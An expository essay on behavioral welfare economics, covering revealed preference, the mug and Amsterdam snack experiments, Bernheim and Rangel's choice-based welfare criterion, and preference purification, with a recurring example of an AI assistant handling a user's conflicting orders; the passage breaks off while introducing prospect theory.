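# Behavioral welfare economics and the problem of telling a person's mistakes from their preferences

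## Why biased choices are a problem for measuring welfare

Behavioral welfare economics studies how to judge whether people are better or worse off when their choices contradict one another. Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person. For more than half a century, economists measured it mainly by what people choose, assuming that people choose what is good for them. Experimenters then found that the same people choose differently when a seemingly trivial feature of the situation changes. Economists have since had to decide which choices still count as evidence about welfare and which to set aside as mistakes.

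Suppose that last week, just after lunch, a woman told her AI assistant to order fruit for a meeting later in the month. Today, at five in the afternoon, she tells it to order chocolate bars instead. Nothing about the meeting has changed. Most people would say that the assistant should follow the newer instruction, since she has the right to change her mind. But that right doesn't determine which order is better for her. If the assistant asks her, it gets a third choice, which may also depend on the time of day and the wording of the question, so it has to interpret that choice too.

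### Reading welfare from choice

The standard economic approach to such questions is revealed preference, which infers a person's preferences from their choices. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, if a person picks option X from a set that also contains option Y, then X is at least as good as Y for that person. The method yields a usable ranking only if the person's choices are consistent. A common minimum requirement is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, under which a person who picks X when Y is available never picks Y and rejects X from another set containing both.

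When people's choices are consistent, economists can replace a hard question about welfare with an easier one about choice. In a 2016 paper on the foundations of the field, the Stanford economist Bernheim imagines a policy that leads a woman called Norma to eat a salad rather than a sandwich. Whether this makes Norma better off seems to be a matter of opinion, so the economist asks instead whether she would choose the salad, which is a question of fact.

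Bernheim finds three premises beneath this swap:

- Each person is the best judge of their own well-being.
- Coherent and stable preferences govern those judgments.
- Those preferences guide choices, so that people who choose are trying to benefit themselves.

Bernheim offers two reasons for the premise about judging one's own well-being. One is the liberal view that my opinions about my life should prevail because it is my life. The other is that experience is private, so other people can only guess at how things feel to me. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, places the argument from privacy in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, who held that ordinary people know their own situation far better than any official could. Sunstein finds this plausible as a general rule but notes that people choosing an option have to know how it *will* feel, and they may predict that badly.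 They may also lack facts. In one of Sunstein's examples, a person who wants to lose weight orders high-calorie restaurant lunches every day without knowing what is in them.

The method still works when the man is ignorant in this way, because an economist can ask what he would order if he knew. The premise that people have coherent preferences is harder to defend.

### Two experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers each received a coffee mug and stated whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received no mug and stated whether they would rather have a mug or the cash at each of the same amounts. Buyers stated whether they would buy a mug at each price. Sellers and choosers therefore faced the same two outcomes, leaving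 with a mug or with a given sum of money. Yet the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. The median buyer valued it at $2.87, close to the median chooser, so a dislike of spending money explains little of the gap between buyers and sellers. In a repeat with 117 students at another university, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

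Confusion about the rules is not a good explanation either. In related experiments, the same researchers had students trade tokens redeemable for a fixed sum. The trading rules were the same as for the mugs, and the students traded the tokens nearly as often as standard theory predicts.

The mug experiment compares different people, but chance decided who got a mug. The natural reading is that a typical student would refuse $5 for a mug they already owned but would choose $5 over a mug they didn't. Knetsch found the same pattern without using money, in a 1989 experiment that Kahneman and colleagues also report. In a class where every student received a mug and could swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, 89 percent kept the mug. In a class that started with the chocolate, only 10 percent swapped it for a mug. In a third class, where students simply chose between the two, 56 percent chose the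 mug. If the classes were otherwise alike, at least 79 percent of these students would have kept whichever object they got first (89 percent plus the 90 percent who kept the chocolate, minus 100).

The second experiment is close to the case of the meeting. For *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered a free snack, to arrive in a week, to 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and several shops in Amsterdam. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars and salty snacks such as crisps. Some employees ordered right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. Read and van Leeuwen also varied the hour at which they promised to bring the snack, making four groups of 50. The table gives the share of each group that ordered an unhealthy snack.

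| | Snack arrives after lunch | Snack arrives late in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered after lunch | 26% | 56% |
| Ordered late in the afternoon | 44% | 78% |

The difference between the columns makes sense, since people expected to be hungrier at five o'clock and ordered accordingly. The difference between the rows is odd. Being hungry while ordering raised the unhealthy share by 18 percentage points for one delivery time and 22 for the other, even though that hunger would be gone by the time of delivery a week later.

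### Frames and choice reversals

A frame is a feature of the choice situation that can change what a person chooses but that the analyst considers irrelevant to welfare. Examples are the hour of ordering, a default option and the order of a list. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call this an "ancillary condition". They write a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of available options and *d* is the frame. A choice reversal occurs when a person picks *x* over *y* under one frame and *y* over *x* under another, while *X* stays the same.

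The analyst has to decide what belongs in *X* and what in *d*, and can get it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices violate the Weak Axiom if the options are described only by the fruit she takes. The inconsistency disappears if the description also distinguishes taking the last piece of fruit from taking one of two.

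One could explain away every reversal in this way. If "an apple ordered at one o'clock" and "an apple ordered at five" are different goods, the Amsterdam employees were consistent. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that nobody could then use their choices as a guide, because a planner (whoever chooses on another person's behalf) can hand over an apple but not an apple that the person ordered at one o'clock. They therefore suggest treating the conditions of choosing as frames and the conditions of experience as part of the option. Hunger when eating the snack is then part of the option, while hunger when ordering it is part of the frame. People can dispute this practical rule in particular cases, but without some such distinction the idea of a biased choice has no meaning.

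### The inconsistency does not show which choice is wrong

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, explain why the experiments do not show that people made an error or how to correct it. They grant that having just received a mug is hardly a good reason to value it at twice as much. But this leaves open whether the $7.12 valuation by people who had a mug is irrationally high or the $3.12 valuation by people who did not is irrationally low. Kahneman and colleagues did not regard the gap as a mistake. They thought a person's starting position really affects what the person prefers, because giving something up weighs more than failing to gain it.

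The answer affects decisions about much larger sums than the price of a mug. In a 1980 study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, Thaler found that people demanded ten to a hundred times as much to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove an identical risk. An official who wants to value a safety measure by people's own preferences has to use one of those figures, or something in between, but can't tell from their choices which to use.

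Two observers could defend opposite diagnoses of the snack orders. A doctor would probably say that hunger led people to choose badly and that fruit was the better order. Read and van Leeuwen start from the principle that the preferences that matter are those a person will have when the snack arrives. By that standard, the employees who ordered after lunch for a late-afternoon delivery made the mistake, because they failed to foresee their hunger and ordered too much fruit. The psychology is fairly well understood, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Hungry people imagine hunger more vividly, but for a snack that arrives at five o'clock, the vivid picture may be the accurate one.

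A week later, the researchers came back with the snacks and let everyone choose again. Of the 99 people who had ordered fruit, about seven in ten now took something unhealthy, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. The people who gave up fruit may have wanted chocolate all along, or they may have made a sound plan and lapsed. Read and van Leeuwen lean toward a version of the second explanation, in which people were willing to demand self-control of their future selves that they would not exercise on the spot. That is a reasonable guess about motives, but a planner still could not use it to decide which snack to bring.

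### An easy case, and why it is easy

Some choices are plainly mistakes. British households can choose between competing electricity suppliers, and their choice doesn't affect the quality or reliability of the electricity because a separate business distributes it. Wilson and Waddams Price (2010), in *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, found that at least 17 percent of customers who switched only to save money ended up worse off. The effort of searching could explain why someone misses the cheapest deal, but not why they switch to a more expensive one. The researchers also ruled out wrong forecasts of electricity use as an explanation. An early version of the work, Wilson and Waddams Price (2005), *Irrationality in Consumers’ Switching Decisions*, used a survey that deliberately oversampled poorer households. In that survey, a third of those who switched moved to a more expensive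 supplier, losing an average of £16.53 a year.

The economist can call these choices mistakes because the tariffs have an objective ranking, by price, that doesn't depend on the customer's perceptions. Infante and colleagues accept the case for this reason, but observe that there is no comparable ranking of a mug against money or an apple against a Mars bar.

Even with electricity, ranking deals by price is enough to identify mistakes only if the person cares about nothing else. Deller, Giulietti and colleagues, in *Switching Energy Suppliers*, studied a 2012 campaign that used an auction to get cheaper energy deals for people who had signed up. Of the nearly 87,000 households that could save money by accepting, only 27.1 percent did so, and fewer than half accepted even when the saving exceeded £300 a year. Some had doubts about the offer or the switching process, some cared about things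 other than price, and some were short of time. An analyst could call every refusal a mistake only by assuming these reasons away. The customers who switched purely to save money and then paid more are a much safer example of a mistake, because they failed to get what they wanted from switching.

### The circle

For mugs and snacks, we would like a measure that does what price does for electricity. Reported happiness is the obvious candidate, but it also depends on frames. Infante and colleagues note that people's judgments of how satisfied they are with their lives shift with whatever they are attending to. Bernheim gives the example of patients with a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through the abdomen. They report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. Perhaps they have adapted without realizing it, but Bernheim thinks it more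 likely that they have changed what they mean by a middling score.

Without an outside standard, an analyst is likely to argue in a circle. As Bernheim describes it, economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and they infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. For example, an analyst might say that the mug sellers' $7.12 is an error because the mug is really worth about $3 to these students, and cite as evidence the choosers, whose judgment was not distorted by the fear of loss. But calling the effect of ownership a distortion already assumes that the choosers were right. A second analyst could argue that people appreciate a thing properly only once they own it, so $7.12 is the true value and the choosers' $3.12 is the mistake, and the data would fit this account equally well.

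Economists have given four main answers to this problem. Bernheim and Rangel do not judge which of two conflicting choices is the mistake. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Advocates of preference purification, among them the philosopher Daniel Hausman, try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, sound reasoning and self-control. Bernheim later proposed disregarding a choice only when the person has misunderstood the options or their consequences. Infante and colleagues reject the idea that a consistent reasoner is hidden beneath a person's psychology, so they also reject the hope that correcting errors will reveal one true set of preferences.

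## Deferring to every choice that is not contradicted by another

An analyst who can't tell whether the mug sellers or the choosers valued the mug correctly can keep both valuations as evidence and draw only the conclusions that both support. Bernheim and Rangel turned this idea into a full method for measuring welfare.

Bernheim and Rangel use choices as a guide to welfare "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else." Other economists hold that people have true objectives and that choices reveal them. When choices conflict, that view becomes circular, because identifying the mistakes requires knowing the true preferences, which must themselves be inferred from the choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this problem because, when they call *x* better than *y* for someone, they are only saying something about what that person would choose.

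Bernheim gave three possible reasons for deferring to choice in his 2008 lecture *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. Choices may be good proxies for well-being. A general policy of deferring to choice may lead to better government, and so leave people better off even if some of their choices are poor. Or choice may deserve respect in its own right. Evidence that people often choose badly would weaken the first reason but not the third. By 2016 Bernheim deferred to choices for a different reason, that they express people's judgments about their own lives, though his formal method stayed much the same. Thoma (2020) argues that the method survives the objection that no consistent reasoner exists beneath a person's psychology, provided economists rethink its foundations so that they don't appeal to hidden preferences.

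### From choices to a ranking

Bernheim and Rangel define a generalized choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is the frame. They write *C*(*X*, *d*) for the options that the person is willing to choose in that situation. There may be more than one, since a person may be happy with either of two things. The welfare-relevant domain is the collection of situations in which the analyst accepts the person's choices as a guide to welfare. It may include every situation that the analyst's theory of behavior covers, or only some of them.

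The unambiguous choice relation, P\*, then has a short definition:

> *x* P\* *y* if, for every (*X*, *d*) in the welfare-relevant domain where *X* contains both *x* and *y*, the option *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*).

*x* ranks above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. The woman who ordered fruit after lunch and chocolate at five o'clock has given her assistant no ranking of the two. But suppose the caterer also offers rice cakes, and she never orders them at any hour when she could have fruit or chocolate. Then both fruit and chocolate rank above rice cakes, so the assistant can rule out the rice cakes.

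This standard is demanding because a single contrary choice removes a ranking. For a person whose choices are consistent and don't depend on the frame, P\* is the ordinary revealed preference ranking.

### Why the ranking never goes in a circle

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* can't produce a cycle, in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, however erratic the person's choices are. The proof assumes that the domain includes every finite set of options under at least one frame, and that the person always chooses something. A ranking with such a cycle would be useless to a planner, since every option would be worse than some other option.

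Suppose P\* had a cycle, with *x*₁ P\* *x*₂, *x*₂ P\* *x*₃ and so on up to *x*ₙ P\* *x*₁, and the person were offered the whole set {*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ}. She can't choose *x*₂, because she never chooses it when *x*₁ is available. In the same way, *x*₂ rules out *x*₃, and so on through the set, until *x*ₙ rules out *x*₁. She would therefore choose nothing, which contradicts the second assumption, so P\* can't have a cycle.

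P\* can still be intransitive. Suppose a person chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*}, *y* from {*y*, *z*}, *z* from {*x*, *z*} and *x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}, with no frames involved. She never chooses *y* when *x* is available, or *z* when *y* is available, so *x* P\* *y* and *y* P\* *z*. Transitivity would require *x* P\* *z*, but she chose *z* from {*x*, *z*}. She also chose *x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}, so *z* P\* *x* does not hold either, and *x* and *z* are unranked.

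This example avoids a cycle only because it includes the choice from all three options. If an analyst knew only the three choices between pairs, the definition would give *x* P\* *y*, *y* P\* *z* and *z* P\* *x*.

Even without transitivity, a planner can find at least one option in every finite set that nothing else in the set beats, as long as there are no cycles. Bernheim and Rangel call any such option a weak welfare optimum. It need not be what the person would choose from that set. They imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any other single flavor, and over taking nothing, but who takes nothing when the shop offers thirty flavors. One could argue that taking nothing is best for this shopper, or that strawberry is best and thirty flavors were too many to think about. Under P\*, strawberry and taking nothing are both optimal.

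### Why this criterion and not another

Other rankings also respect choice, including one that never places any option above another. Bernheim and Rangel argue for P\* because it ranks as many pairs as possible without ever overruling the person.

A criterion overrules a choice, in their sense, if the person chooses *y* from some set in the domain and the criterion ranks another member of that set above *y*. By definition, P\* never does this. Suppose another criterion ranks *x* above *y* where P\* does not. Since P\* doesn't rank *x* above *y*, the person must have chosen *y* in some situation where *x* was available, and the other criterion overrules that choice. A criterion that never overrules a choice can therefore rank *x* above *y* only if P\* does too.

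The proof is sound, but it will persuade only someone who already wants a criterion that never overrules choices within the domain. A doctor who thinks the five o'clock chocolate order was a lapse wants a criterion that can overrule it, which the proof rules out. To set the order aside, the doctor has to argue that it shouldn't be in the domain.

### A range instead of a price

The method gives a range of monetary values. In Bernheim's example, a person would accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame. Here is how that person would choose between the object and three sums of cash in the frames that produce the lowest and highest valuations.

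| Offer | When valuing the object at $3 | When valuing the object at $5 | Ranking under P\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or $2 | Object | Object | Object above $2 |
| Object or $4 | $4 | Object | None |
| Object or $6 | $6 | $6 | $6 above object |

The analyst concludes that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to this person, and doesn't try to narrow the range further. A program that charged the person $2 for the object would make them better off, and one that charged $6 would make them worse off. The method can't determine whether a charge of $4 would make them better or worse off.

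Economists often ask how much money would make up for a change, an amount called the compensating variation. Bernheim and Rangel define two such amounts. If the payment is above the higher one, the person would unambiguously choose the new situation plus the money over the old situation, and if it is below the lower one, they would unambiguously choose the old situation. If someone takes the object away, the two amounts are $5 and $3.

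The range is more useful when the valuations are closer together. If a typical student in the mug experiment would have valued the mug at $7.12 as an owner and $3.12 as a chooser, the range is wide but still narrow enough to reject a scheme that charges students $10 a mug. For the small risk of sudden death in Thaler's study, the range would be so wide that the costs of many real safety measures would fall inside it.

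When a policy changes only the frame, such as by listing the fruit before the chocolate, the lower figure is never above zero and the upper figure is never below it, so the analyst can't conclude that the policy helps or harms anyone. Advocates of nudges, which steer people by changing defaults or presentation, usually say that nudges make people better off, but under this method they can say so only after excluding some of the choices people made without the nudge.

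### Separating the option from the frame

All of this assumes that the analyst has sorted the features of a situation into options and frames. Bernheim and Rangel treat the conditions under which a person experiences an outcome as part of the option, and the conditions under which the person chooses as part of the frame. They defend this rule by asking what happens when someone else takes over the choice.

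Suppose a planner has to give a person either a red car or a green one. It makes sense for the planner to ask which one the person would choose, because a car's color doesn't depend on who chooses it. Now suppose the person picks *x* over *y* when choosing on the day, but *y* over *x* when choosing the day before. As with the apples, one could remove the conflict by making the chooser and the day part of each option. But when the planner chooses, the options become "*x* chosen by the planner today" and "*y* chosen by the planner today," and the person has never chosen between those.

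If the description left out who is choosing and mentioned only the day, a planner who copied the person's choices would provide *x* when deciding today but would have provided *y* yesterday. What is good for the person would then depend on when the planner decided. Bernheim and Rangel observe that no existing work on such reversals adopts this standard.

The argument shows what an analyst has to assume to use choices as a guide for a planner, but it doesn't show that the manner of choosing never affects how well a person's life goes. Bernheim's 2008 lecture contains a case where it does. A man divides a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty keeping it all. He would be happier if someone else imposed a division that gave him everything, since he would get the money without the guilt. Letting him choose whether to hand over the decision doesn't help, because he would feel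 responsible for that too. He may therefore choose the equal division in every situation anyone could set up. The equal division would then rank above the unequal one under P\*, although a planner could make him happier by imposing the unequal one.

Bernheim used this case against economists who try to infer well-being from choices. It shows a drawback of the method if welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person, though not if welfare is *defined* by choice. The problem arises even though the man's choices are consistent.

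Analysts may also draw the line between options and frames elsewhere, and the definitions and proofs will still work. Bernheim and Rangel see this flexibility as an advantage. If two analysts disagree about a policy because they drew the line differently, they can at least see why they disagree.

### Leaving choices out

Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst remove situations from the domain, a step they call pruning. Since P\* ranks *x* above *y* only if no situation in the domain contradicts that ranking, pruning can add rankings but never remove them. This makes it powerful and easy to abuse. The doctor can rank fruit above chocolate by dropping the five o'clock orders, and a chocolate lover can get the opposite ranking by dropping the lunchtime orders.

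For this reason they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude a choice. That person should state the judgment openly and, where possible, justify it by objective criteria, preferably with evidence that the chooser misperceived the options. Suppose someone chooses *x* when hearing both options described aloud, and *y* when part of the description is in writing. The choices alone give no reason to favor either option. But if the room was too dark to read in, or an eye doctor reports that the person is blind, most people would go by the choice of *x*. Bernheim later built a general test for mistakes on this kind of evidence. Where the evidence is thin, the two economists suggest marking a situation as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusions change when choices made in it are included again.

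They consider several other grounds for pruning and find problems with each. One is to ask the person which of two conflicting choices should count. But the answer is another choice, made in its own frame. Adding it to the domain can only remove rankings, unless the analyst also throws out the choice that the person disowned. To do that, the analyst needs some reason to trust the answer more than the original choice, and asking the person for that reason only produces another answer with the same problem. An assistant that goes back to ask the woman about her snack order is in this position. Her answer may be very good evidence, but if so, it is for some reason other than the fact that she chose it.

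Majority rule, which ignores the exceptions when someone usually chooses *x* over *y*, is little better. An analyst can multiply frames at will by varying small details, so there is no neutral way to count them. A rare frame may also be the best one, for instance if a person understands the options only when someone presents them in one unusual way. Keeping only simple choices between pairs can bring back the cycle among *x*, *y* and *z*.

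In extreme cases, pruning leaves almost no choices to defer to. Bernheim and Rangel mention young children and people with Alzheimer's disease, most or all of whose choices may be suspect. In these cases they accept paternalism, and suggest using the choices of people who are otherwise similar but whose decision-making is sound.

### Retirement savings and the default rate

*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) applied the method to the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Employees can choose what share of their pay to contribute, but the default rate, which applies if they do nothing, strongly affects how much they contribute. The default is a frame, so an employee who would keep either a 3 percent or a 6 percent default, whichever they were given, makes conflicting choices about how much to save.

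The researchers considered four explanations: the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring, in which the default shapes people's idea of a suitable rate. They used models with realistic parameter values to work out which default is best, how much the choice of default matters and how much ambiguity remains. All three results depended on the explanation and on which choices the analyst includes in the domain.

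An invented case shows why the domain matters. Suppose that moving to her preferred rate is worth $400 to an employee. When the form is in front of her, she puts it off as though filling it in would cost her $1,000. When asked a month ahead to commit to filling it in, she agrees, as though the cost were $50. If both choices count, the cost of the form is between $50 and $1,000, and the analyst can't say whether she is better off changing her rate or leaving it alone. She should clearly change it if only the advance choice counts, and clearly leave it alone if only the choice on the day counts.

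Despite this dependence, Bernheim and colleagues found reasonably robust grounds for setting the default contribution rate at either the highest rate that the employer matches or zero. An employer choosing between them needs a view about why its workers stick with defaults and which of their choices to count. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describe the study as the first to apply P\* to choice data, and point out that it needed extra assumptions about the form of people's utility and about how frames affect their choices. The study therefore does not measure welfare without a theory of behavior.

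### Does the criterion rank too little?

Adding a frame to the domain can remove rankings but can't create any. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that P\* therefore typically leaves many pairs unranked, and more of them as the data grow. This is awkward, since more evidence normally helps. They would rather make a testable assumption about how errors arise and use it to infer the person's preferences. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue for basing welfare judgments on a model of how people choose.

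Bernheim and Rangel concede part of this. They write that if the domain covered every conceivable situation, inconsistencies might be so common that choice would be nearly useless as a guide. They also warn that, in a standard model of people who put too much weight on the present, the method may be able to rank plans only over short horizons. That would cover brief procrastination but not saving for retirement.

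This also makes one of their theorems look less impressive. They prove that a competitive market outcome is efficient for almost any pattern of consumer behavior, as long as every choice counts and the usual market failures are absent. But "efficient" here means only that there is no feasible alternative that everyone would unambiguously choose over the outcome, so the fewer pairs P\* ranks, the more easily an outcome qualifies as efficient.

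Their main reply is that behavior is mostly coherent. They prove that as a person's choices come closer to those of a consistent chooser, P\* approaches the standard ranking and the money range approaches the standard single figure. How much P\* can rank therefore depends on how consistently people actually choose.

Bouacida and Martin tested this on two sets of data. One came from an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti in which 102 students chose from every possible menu of four payment plans. The other covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. Fifty-three percent of the students and all of the shoppers chose inconsistently, in that their ordinary revealed preferences formed a cycle. Bouacida and Martin treated every choice as relevant to welfare, which makes P\* least likely to rank any options. They then counted how many options in each choice set remained unbeaten.

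For the students with inconsistent choices, P\* left an average of 1.32 options per menu, out of an average of about two and a half. For the shoppers it left 1.31, from much larger sets. To check that P\* wasn't leaving the wrong options, the researchers also used a score equal to the share of choices a theory predicts correctly minus the share of options it allows. The score was 0.46 out of a possible 0.58 for the inconsistent students, and 0.95 out of 0.96 for the shoppers.

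According to an earlier version of the paper, P\* gives no clear guidance for most choice patterns that one could write down, but it gives tight predictions for most patterns that people actually produced. The critics' worry therefore seemed natural and is right about what could happen, but it is mostly wrong about the ordinary choices people make among payment plans and groceries.

Nobody can observe a shopper choosing from every possible set of goods, so the assumption behind the proof fails in the grocery data, and P\* contained a cycle for about a fifth of the shoppers. Incomplete data also cause a problem for the original definition, under which two options each rank above the other if the person has never chosen either one when the other was available. Bouacida and Martin therefore follow Manzini and Mariotti and rank *x* above *y* only if the person has also chosen *x* at least once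 when *y* was available.

These results also come from settings where nobody was trying to produce reversals. The researchers who handed out mugs and took snack orders at different hours, by contrast, chose frames they expected to matter. An analyst who adds frames of that kind for every pair of options could still lose most of the ranking, and would then have to rely on pruning.

Rubinstein and Salant have another objection, which more data can't answer. Suppose someone ranks four options from best to worst on two occasions, first as *c*, *b*, *a*, *d* and then as *d*, *b*, *a*, *c*. Both answers place *b* above *a*, so *b* ranks above *a* under P\*. Suppose also that a person who puts two options in the wrong order reverses everything that truly lies between them. If the true ranking were *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*, the second answer would have *c* and *d* the wrong way round, so it should also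 have reversed *b* and *a*, but it didn't. Rubinstein and Salant show that every other ranking with *b* above *a* also fails. Only *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* and *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* fit both answers, and both place *a* above *b*, the opposite of P\*.

The result depends on that theory of error, which readers may reject. But the example proves that choices can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong, if the same kind of error affects each of them. Sunstein's dieter, for example, orders the high-calorie lunch every day, so it ranks above the salad under P\*. An analyst who learns that he doesn't know what is in the lunch can prune those orders, but then has no choices from which to rank the two meals. The analyst must either inform him and wait to see what he orders, or predict what he would order if he knew.

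Such a prediction needs some account of how he chooses. In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira uses Manzini and Mariotti's phrase for what the economist is looking for, a reliable "way to disrespect choice." Bernheim answers that economists only partly understand most of the processes behind choice, and that modeling them often requires stronger assumptions than the evidence supports. An economist with the wrong model could wrongly rank *a* above *b* against everything the person has ever chosen.

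## Recovering the preferences behind the errors

Advocates of preference purification accept the risk of using a wrong model because they think economists often know enough about a bias to correct for it. If you know that a bathroom scale reads two kilos too high, you can still use it to find your weight. Similarly, an analyst who knows how a bias distorts choice could work back from the distorted choice to what the person wants.

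A person's latent preferences are the ones they would act on if they made no errors. Their decision procedure is the process that turns those preferences into behavior, including any biases. In *Behavioral Public Economics*, Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) sum up the approach as the principle that economists who know enough about the decision procedure can invert it to recover, from people's choices, both their preferences and the unknown features of the procedure, such as the size of a bias.

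The best-known statement of the goal is in Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*, where they say they want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves." But they think people often choose against their own judgment, so they need to say which choices would express it. Their answer, which Infante and colleagues quote, is that people make bad decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

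Thaler and Sunstein describe a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever food is displayed prominently. The director can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because that depends on the display. To serve the customers' values rather than her own, she could instead consider what each would take with perfect attention, knowledge and self-control, and arrange the counter accordingly.

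This works only if the idealized customer would take the same food wherever it stood on the counter. Thaler and Sunstein never defend that assumption, which Infante and colleagues reject and Hausman tries to support. They also don't explain how to find out what the idealized customer would take, though other economists have proposed methods for particular biases.

### Bets on a fair coin

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) begin with mistakes about facts. Their analyst infers a person's beliefs from bets, then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, the analyst looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains what the person does in other situations.

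Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times in a row. A bettor will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next flip is heads, and at most 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is tails. After six tails she would swap the two prices, and before any flips she would pay 50 cents for either ticket. Each ticket pays 50 cents on average, so buying the tails ticket at 60 cents loses her 10 cents on average, and turning down the heads ticket at 45 cents forgoes an average gain of 5 cents.

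To infer her beliefs, the analyst has to assume that she values a dollar equally whichever way the coin lands, and that for such small sums she will pay what she thinks a ticket is worth on average. Her prices then imply that she puts the chance of heads at 40 percent and tails at 60 percent. A dislike of risk can't explain the gap, since it would lower both prices.

Köszegi and Rabin describe a bet on a coin flip that requires assuming even less about the person. A correct bet on tails wins her a dollar with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins it with probability 0.55. If she still bets on tails, she must think tails more likely, as long as she prefers a better chance of a dollar to a worse one and doesn't care how the coin lands apart from the money.

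The bettor seems to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. One could instead insist that she makes no mistake and just enjoys backing tails after heads and heads after tails, but that explanation is far less natural. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky."

That diagnosis can then reveal something about her tastes. Kőszegi and Rabin give an example in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. A person who has just seen a coin land heads three times chooses between two gambles on the next flip. One gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The other gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She takes the first, although with a fresh coin she always takes the gamble with more fruit. If she now expects tails, she is choosing four oranges over five apples, which suggests that she prefers oranges.

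We can even estimate how much she likes oranges. Say that she puts the chance of tails at 60 percent, like the bettor, and that an apple is worth *a* to her and an orange *o*, however many she has. Then her choice means that

> 0.4 × 4*a* + 0.6 × 4*o* > 0.4 × 5*o* + 0.6 × 5*a*,

which simplifies to *o* > 3.5*a*. A planner who has to give her some fruit should give her oranges. A planner who has to pick one of the two gambles for her should pick the one she rejected, because with a fair coin it gives her more of both fruits on average.

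Sometimes asking her would not help. After three heads she also prefers a gamble that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, which costs her $2.50 on average. She would do better with a new coin, even if the smaller prize in each gamble were a dollar lower, because she would then pick the better bet. But given a choice of coins, she might well pick the old one, since its smaller prizes are a dollar higher and she thinks she can predict it. If she always did so, the old coin would rank above the new one under P\*, but purification allows the planner to overrule her.

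### When the cause of the mistake is unclear

The inference from bets to beliefs fails if the person has another stake in the event. An investor whose savings are in the stock market might pay 60 cents for a dollar that she receives only if the market falls, because she would need the money then. An analyst could easily mistake this insurance for a belief that the market will probably fall.

Köszegi and Rabin think the method could still help with investors who trade too much. Small investors lose a substantial part of their returns to the costs of constant trading. They may enjoy trading enough to pay for it, or they may wrongly believe that the stocks they buy will do better than others. If they also bet that those stocks will outperform, the mistaken belief becomes a much more likely explanation.

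Knowing what to do is harder when two kinds of error could produce the same behavior. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics, and would commit to it now if she could, but who asks for them during labor. Her later choice is the better guide to her preferences if she could not imagine the pain beforehand, but her earlier choice is better if she understood the pain and lacked the self-control to go through with her plan.

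The snack orders in Amsterdam raise the same difficulty. Projection bias is people's tendency to underestimate how much their wants will change when their situation does. To correct for it, Köszegi and Rabin suggest assuming that people understand hunger when they are hungry and fullness when they are full. We should then trust the orders placed at the same time of day as the snack was due to arrive. But this identifies the mistaken orders only for someone who already accepts that projection bias caused them. A doctor who blames weak self-control would trust the orders placed after lunch, no matter when the snack was due.

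Köszegi and Rabin reply that economists routinely deal with rival theories, and can look for other behavior that the two theories predict differently. They also point out that anyone who infers welfare from choices makes assumptions that choices can't confirm, such as that an option is just as good for a person when someone else picks it. That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to making assumptions at all, but it doesn't help the planner decide between fruit and chocolate.

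### A patient who cannot be asked

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, propose a correction for people to use when they make decisions on a client's behalf. Infante and colleagues explain it with the example of a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but her answers conflict. Bleichrodt and his coauthors would prefer that the doctor go through the conflicts with her and let her reconsider. Because she is unconscious, they would correct her answers with a formula instead.

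They rely on two theories of choice under risk. They take expected utility theory as the right way to choose for the patient. In this theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They take prospect theory as an account of how the patient actually answered. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, give losses more weight than gains, and overweight small probabilities while underweighting large ones.

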